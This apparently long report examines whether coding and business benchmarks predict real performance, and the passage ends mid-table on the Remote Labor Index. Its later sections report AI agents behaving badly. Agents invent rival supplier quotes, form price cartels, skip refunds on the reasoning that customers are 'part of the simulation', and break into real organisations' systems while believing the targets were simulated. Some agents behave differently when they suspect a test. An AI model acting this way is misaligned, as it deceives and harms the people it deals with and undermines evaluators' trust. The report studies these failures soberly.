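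About 91% of the 500 tasks would take an engineer who knows the code less than an hour, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 tasks from Django.

Agents have nearly reached the maximum score. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes about 97% of the tasks overall. The model passes 98% of those that should take under 15 minutes, 97% of those under an hour, 90% of those under four hours and all three of the longest.

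### Eighteen tasks reviewed by METR's own staff

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a first comparison between tests and human judgement. It used 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, wrote code that passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 points).

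METR's staff then read one submission for each of 15 issues and judged that the project could merge none of them without substantial further work. Eleven had failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence about whether code that passes is good enough to merge. One of the four didn't implement the core function correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to maintain.

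Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none that were ready about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they weren't the projects' maintainers.

The estimate of repair time may be more useful than the count of zero mergeable submissions. METR judged that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing submissions mergeable, about a third of the average time the issues originally took. The average estimate for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a developer could have saved time by starting from the agent's code, at least when it passed the tests. Both projects require more documentation and testing than most software, so a team building a small internal tool might have accepted some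 of the code as it was.

### Maintainers who didn't know who wrote the patch

For the larger study, in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from test runs that Epoch AI had recorded with five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

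The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. METR told them that some patches came from people but not which ones. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

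Hiding who wrote a patch matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed the automatic checks. For added tests, one of the most routine kinds of change, 79.5% were willing if a person had written it and 61.5% if an AI had. Willingness was lower for AI code in all eight kinds of change. METR's maintainers were not told whether a patch came from a person or an AI, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised a human patch because it was already in their project.

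The maintainers also reviewed each issue several times, with patches from different models, and might have become stricter or more lenient. METR compared decisions in earlier and later rounds and found no sign of this.

### Adjusting for human patches that the maintainers rejected

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one of them had in fact been good enough to merge. Reviewers differ in taste, and the same reviewer may decide differently on another day. A perfect agent would therefore probably not have scored 100% either, so METR reports the agents' results as a share of the human figure:

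adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68.

A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%, which is 0.34 divided by the human patches' merge rate of 0.68. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps:

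| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, about four in ten passing patches were not good enough. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as a reviewer's error and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. It is the same formula used to correct a web grader's score, with a false-fail rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero. The second assumption is doubtful, because in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nine of 30 agent-written fixes for slow code that maintainers had merged brought no significant gain in speed or made the program slower. If METR's maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of the inadequate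 patches that had passed the tests, 51% of the passing patches would be good enough, instead of 58%.

The 68% acceptance rate for human-written patches is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's published error margins don't include. If the true rate were anywhere from 55% to 81%, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so the maintainers would still be stricter than the tests.

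A more serious uncertainty is how many good patches the tests rejected, since the study counts them as failures. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for one of them. METR therefore considers such errors rare, and correcting for them at that rate hardly changes the results. But the 27 issues weren't a random sample, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which would close about half of the adjusted gap.

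The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had 19 issues and one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards. None of the reviewers came from Django, which supplies almost half of the benchmark.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, even though they had passed the tests. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. Many worked but had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

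The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more often that its passing patches didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

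Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. Almost all the human patches were close, averaging 90%, so the maintainers who rejected them mostly wanted small changes. If a rating above 80% counts as a pass, the raw gap for the agents shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it comes from patches that needed only small changes.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. To estimate it, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length and found where the curve crosses 50%. The benchmark gives only ranges of length, so METR counted a task of 15 minutes to an hour as √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes.

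| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times as long when measured by tests as when measured by the maintainers' review. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length, and a two-minute horizon is shorter than nearly all of them.

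The tests and the maintainers also ranked the models differently. Sonnet 4.5 came first in both rankings, but GPT-5 was second by tests and tied for last by maintainers' decisions with a model more than a year older. The rank correlation is about 0.5. This proves little with five models and such rough estimates, though GPT-5's lower rank fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality. The test scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differed by one patch and would not have helped a team choosing between them to judge the code it would have to review.

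### Whether the gap is growing

If agents improve faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, benchmark trends will overstate progress. METR estimates that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. A difference of that size could arise by chance about 8% of the time, and METR calls the evidence weak.

The result also depends on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

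Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that passing patches are getting worse. The published figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, after the adjustment, the merge rate would have risen by only about 16 points a year, slightly less than it did. A forecaster could correct for a gap like this, as with the invented shopping sites.

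Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out each of the five models in turn, predicted its merge rate from the other four, and compared three kinds of trend by their squared error. A constant rate had the lowest error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

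The data can't support such a strong claim. The three trends missed by about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, and these differences are tiny compared with the standard error of about 6 points in each model's adjusted merge rate. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage, because when the oldest model is left out, the line has to be extrapolated from four models released within about seven months of 2025. Those seven months are also the only basis for the claim about a year without progress. The reanalysis does establish that five merge rates are too few to show a steady rise.

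Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected to its choice of models, which mixes flagships with cheaper models and ends before Claude Opus 4.5, the release with which many programmers noticed a jump in quality. One reader suspected that projects also accept fewer than half of human contributions on the first attempt.

### One attempt without feedback

The study's main limitation is that each agent had a single attempt, while human contributors usually get comments, revise their code and submit it again. METR says it hasn't shown that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, and it expects that better prompts and instructions would fix many of the faults. The merge rate is the right measure for someone who wants to merge an agent's work without reviewing it, but it is less informative for a developer who is willing to send the agent two or three comments.

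The review also departed from normal practice. Projects usually run automatic checks on every proposed change, known as continuous integration, which report failed tests and formatting errors before anyone reads the code. These checks no longer worked on the old versions, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed the tests. With working checks, an agent could have corrected its formatting before a maintainer saw it. The study favored the agents in another respect, because METR told maintainers not to object to missing tests, which were the most common fault in the four passing submissions of 2025.

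The harness that produced the patches tended to give lower scores than the models' developers reported, and Epoch AI has since replaced it. METR guesses that a better harness would raise test scores and merge rates about equally, but hasn't tested this. The study also used older models. As The Decoder noted when it came out, the study doesn't cover GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which much of the enthusiasm for AI coding at the time was about. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models seem to speed up experienced developers, whereas the models of early 2025 slowed them down.

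### Tests that reject valid fixes

In February 2026, a few weeks before METR's study appeared, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour not mentioned in the issue, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

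In one task, the agent must make a tool called pyreverse use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the human programmer created but the issue description doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Another task comes from a patch that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The agent gets a description of one of them, but the tests cover all three.

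The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10% from a review of 40 tasks that leading agents had failed.

Claude Opus 5 fails only about 16 of the 500 tasks, even though so many faulty tests should lower scores, as false fails did on WebArena. It therefore passes at least about 66 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may be good at guessing what the tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code. It may also have seen the answers, because the projects, issues and fixes are public and models train on public code.

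OpenAI found clear signs of such contamination. GPT-5.2 reproduced the programmer's exact fix when given a short phrase from the Django login issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and solution when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require an option called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it around version 4.1.

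Contamination affects the maintainers' verdicts too. An agent that reproduces the original fix from its training data will pass the tests and probably satisfy a maintainer, so both scores may be higher than they would be on new issues. METR's study measures only the difference between the tests' and maintainers' verdicts on the same old issues, so the gap between SWE-bench Verified test scores and the merge rate on new issues could be larger than 24 points.

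OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic pipeline flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then confirmed 200 as broken, while human engineers confirmed 249, with five engineers reviewing each task.

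If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% passes at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because the engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks the main fault was tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to the tests' original purpose. Programmers wrote them to check particular changes, often after long discussions with colleagues, and did not intend them to judge other solutions.

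### Unneeded edits by 18 models

Maintainers' complaints about code quality are hard to measure without maintainers, but software can check whether a patch changes more than it has to. Unnecessary changes make a patch slower to review and may cause new problems. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, for unnecessary changes, using 6,728 patches that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

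They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and ran the tests again. A block counted as needed only if the tests failed without it. For example, if a patch has five blocks and the tests fail when any one of four is undone, its share of needed code is 80%.

On average, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with nearly 14% in the human programmers' patches. The typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation, which a maintainer may well welcome. More than 80% of the agents' patches added or changed tests, whereas every passing submission METR reviewed in 2025 was faulted for missing tests. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files.

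In further checks, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program does, for example by hiding an error on certain inputs. Whether agents leave less unneeded code than people depends on the method. Agents do 4.5 points worse than people, instead of 2.3 points better, in a stricter version that also counts a block as needed if it makes the same change in behaviour as the human patch. That version favours the humans because it uses their patch as the standard.

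Across the 18 models, the test score had almost no relation to the share of needed code (rank correlation −0.10). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 80.6% and 81.4% of the tasks, but Gemini left about 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task as Claude. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the correlation was −0.59. Models that solved more of those tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, so a buyer who chose the top scorer would probably have had more of it to review.

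When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify every part of their patches and drop what they couldn't justify, the models removed about a third of the unneeded code and broke only 1.8% of the patches. This modest improvement supports METR's expectation that better instructions would help. Nobody has yet asked maintainers whether they would object to the blocks of code the method flags.

### Newer models and graders that imitate a maintainer

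No one appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects wrote 150 tasks and specified what a patch must do before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many lesser requirements, such as readability, it meets.

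Tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges its style. Unlike SWE-bench, the evaluation also requires that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem, and that the patch stay within set limits on the files it changes and the lines it adds. If the agent's function name differs from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests, which would have prevented the unfair failures in the pyreverse task.

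In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% is low partly because it covers only the hardest tasks, so quoting it alone makes the model look much worse than the full set does. These scores include partial credit and aren't merge rates, so they can't be compared directly with METR's 33%.

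A published example shows how strict FrontierCode's requirements can be. The task is to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings that run over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, but the patch fails because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changes the function. A maintainer might well reject it for that reason, but in a real review the fix would take one comment and a minute or two. On FrontierCode, the patch gets zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't work at all.

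Later models do much better. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition's researchers first suspected a bug, but found in daily use that the model's improvement matched the increase in its score. This evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from Anthropic describing praise from its customer. Cognition also revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives no credit to runs that looked up the solution online, and version 2.0 has since replaced it on the public leaderboard.

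FrontierCode grades patches using maintainers' criteria, but no maintainer looks at the individual patches. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode passes bad solutions far less often than SWE-Bench Pro does, though OpenAI considers 30% of SWE-Bench Pro broken. To find out whether FrontierCode's grades predict which patches maintainers would merge, Cognition could show a sample of graded patches, mixed with human patches as in METR's study, to maintainers who did not help write the tasks.

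Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, also grades more than correctness and reports what it calls a tasteful solve rate. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) announced a three-way tie at 34.7% between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both pass about 96–97% of SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks there are different and probably easier, so the 62-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the grading. Each of the three models solved 33 Senior SWE-Bench tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. A team that ran all three models, with a reviewer able to pick the best patch for each task, could therefore have solved two-thirds more tasks than a team that used only one.

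## A simulated shop and a real one: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Unlike a coding task, which ends when the agent submits its patch, a business keeps running, so a bad order in the first week can leave it short of cash in the tenth. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by letting them run businesses, built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, and later worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop with real customers.

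### How the simulated business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) starts the agent with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the web for products, orders them from wholesalers by email, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the $2 fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the most recent part of its history, so it has tools for keeping notes.

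GPT-4o plays the wholesalers, much as a model plays the customer in τ-bench, and bases its replies on web search results about the real company. The customers never write to the agent. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. If a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. To price well, the agent has to find the best point on a fixed curve that GPT-4o guessed.

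The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which counts its cash plus any unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs, with these results among others:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
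| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude's average doesn't show how much its runs varied. Its net worth grew in only three of the five, and much of that growth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

The scoring also favoured agents that gave up early. Simulated time passes only when the agent acts, so an agent that stops working stops paying the fee. In its worst run, Claude sold nothing and finished with $476, more than the average for GPT-4o, which sold an average of 258 items per run.

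Most failed runs began when the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. A person could have checked again later, but in one run Claude declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that a full memory caused such breakdowns. Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and the correlation between the two dates across the models was only 0.17.

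### Version 2 and its human baseline

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs drew on its real machines when designing this version, so any resemblance between the simulated problems and those of a real shop is partly by design. That makes the resemblance weaker evidence that the benchmark predicts real performance than if the simulation had come first.

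In an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest balance, followed by GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines and can email one another.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year of version 2, nearly six times as much as Opus 5 earned against rivals. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to beat the human baseline. The result reversed because the baseline changed from one unprepared person working for five hours to an estimate of what somebody could achieve. Neither baseline shows how much an experienced vending machine operator would earn.

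Vending-Bench also ranks some models differently than other tests of long tasks do. Opus 4.8 completed more of OSWorld 2.0 than Opus 4.7 but earned less in the simulated business. The final balances don't explain this difference. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another simulated vending test, notes that outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

### A month in Anthropic's office

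Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the real shop. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the company's Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. They also posed as the wholesaler, because the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so this part of the shop was mocked.

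Claudius lost money. It was good at finding sellers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in its net worth came from buying many cubes and selling them at a loss.

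Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and they talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. After one employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but resumed them within days.

Its oddest behaviour began on March 31, when it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

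### Better tools and weary customers

The shop did much better in its second phase. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. However, several things had changed at once. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had also gained customer records, a web browser, a display of what it had paid for each item, and the ability to collect payment before ordering.

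Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less, and Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite it. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled.

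Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* supports this. The newsroom's machine also had a chief executive agent and started with $1,000, but it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. The reporters were trying to break it, so the trial is weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary office.

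Some of the remaining failures in Anthropic's offices were legal mistakes rather than problems with discounts. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to buy onions months later at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

### The two businesses compared

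| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | A demand formula for each product | Real customers, some wanting items with no obvious price |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, with adversarial suppliers in version 2 | Andon Labs posing as the wholesaler in the first phase |
| Customers | Simulated purchases, with refund demands in version 2 | Employees who bargain and play tricks on Slack |
| Tools | Email, web search, notes and a second agent | Similar tools at first, then customer records, item costs and a browser |
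| Human help | None | Restocking, approval of purchases and rescue from bad deals |
| Length | Up to 222 simulated days in version 1, and a year in version 2 | About a month, then a second phase lasting months |

The simulation did reveal an important weakness in agents, which can turn a minor setback into a crisis. In Vending-Bench, a late delivery led Claude to contact the FBI. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar case on real machines. When Andon Labs staff were slow to handle some refunds, a chief executive agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many pointless tasks. Vending-Bench also showed agents pricing too low. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did but ended with less money.

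The first version of Vending-Bench couldn't test how easily customers could manipulate the agent, because its simulated customers had no way to ask for a discount. It also left out theft, impersonation and employment law. These gaps matter because the most expensive mistakes in the real shops came from conversations with customers. Vending-Bench 2 added pressure mainly from suppliers, who had caused little trouble in the real office shop, where one friendly company acted as the wholesaler.

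However, Anthropic's employees are unusual customers. Andon Labs reports that at most of its locations, people tried to trick its agents several times a day, and it accepts that this makes the tests less realistic. An agent in an ordinary office might lose less money.

Human help, by contrast, makes the real results look better than an unsupervised agent's would. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by agents built on six models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human intervention. One agent held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, the goods it had promised for a total of $40 would have cost about $493,000, or 35 times the total sales of all seven machines. It cancelled orders only after somebody questioned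 the plan and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. Another agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to people who had copied an employee's Slack profile, but no order went through because a person had to approve the purchase.

The available results can't establish a correlation between simulated and real performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting money in the simulation, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money running the office shop a few months later, but this compares two different models and includes only one real shop. Later models did better in both settings, which is mild evidence that improvement in the simulation carries over, but the shop's tools, rules and customers changed along with the models. It's also unknown whether models would rank the same in both settings, because Andon Labs used six models on its real machines but didn't report a profit or loss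 for each.

### A boutique and a café

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes how the project grew into stores and cafés within a year. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong early trade, though some customers may have come out of curiosity. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna manages a boutique called Andon Market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report of no customers and fast-growing losses there. The shops are in different cities and trades, so the difference in their results is weak evidence about the agents.

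Luna's work does point to two weaknesses that a simulation can test. In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly wrote long daily summaries and never reread them.

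The second weakness is that agents have difficulty acting without a prompt, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Vending-Bench may hide this weakness because it tells an idle agent to continue with its mission. In the shop, people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal, so the decision wasn't the agent's alone. Andon Market still had human staff when KQED visited for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

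### Agents that suspect a simulation

The agents in the offices were too generous, while some recent agents in the simulation have been ruthless. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds and invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Differences in the models and instructions may explain the contrast, but agents may also treat cheating simulated people as harmless. When Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in early 2026, Andon Labs thought it had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, Radio Royal reported. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run. In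 other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could arise by chance about one time in ten. Cheating doesn't reliably lead to a high score, though, since Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude.

Incidents in cybersecurity tests suggest that agents also behave badly where they can cause real harm. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents and attributed them mainly to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth, Anthropic revised its explanation, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued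 their tasks recklessly. Researchers replayed parts of the runs with clearer signs that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal model had originally stopped by itself on realising that the systems were real, but it carried on in most replays. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on.

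A simulated test of conduct can therefore mislead in either direction. An agent that cheats simulated customers may treat real ones better, or it may persuade itself that they are simulated too. An agent that behaves well may do so because it suspects a test. Its own statements aren't enough to tell which is true. Anthropic first took the models' stated beliefs at face value and later decided this was a mistake. Repeating the test in another simulation doesn't remove the doubt. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. For a shop, testers could keep the task fixed and vary how real the customers seem. An agent that pays refunds only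 when customers seem real will finish an obvious simulation with more money, and behave worse in it, than it would in a real shop.

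## Paid projects, merged changes and working time

Andon Labs has run too few shops to relate an agent's profits to its benchmark scores. Freelance jobs and public software projects offer larger samples of real work. Studies of this work measure whether a client would accept the result, whether a software project merges the change, or how much working time the AI saves.

### How people judge a freelance project

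The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The team advertised for 43 kinds of work on the freelance platform Upwork and bought samples of past projects, for an average of $41 each, from the people it hired (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). A smaller number of projects came from commissions and work already published online.

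Each project includes the brief, any files the freelancer needed, the finished work, its price and the hours it took. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, about seven times as long as the median task in OSWorld 2.0.

The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but switched to this holistic evaluation because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes per project on average.

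The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts, but they rejected nearly every project, and two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team also audited all the work that evaluators had marked as successful, which is a better safeguard.

When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. These counts are too small to rank the agents, so evaluators also judged which of two agents' work was closer to acceptable. By these comparisons, Manus would beat Gemini about 64% of the time.

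About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successful projects were mostly audio editing, images, reports and simple data graphics, and tended to be low-priced. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

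### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

Agents now complete far more of the projects. The July results below come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center for AI Safety's update. The November results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
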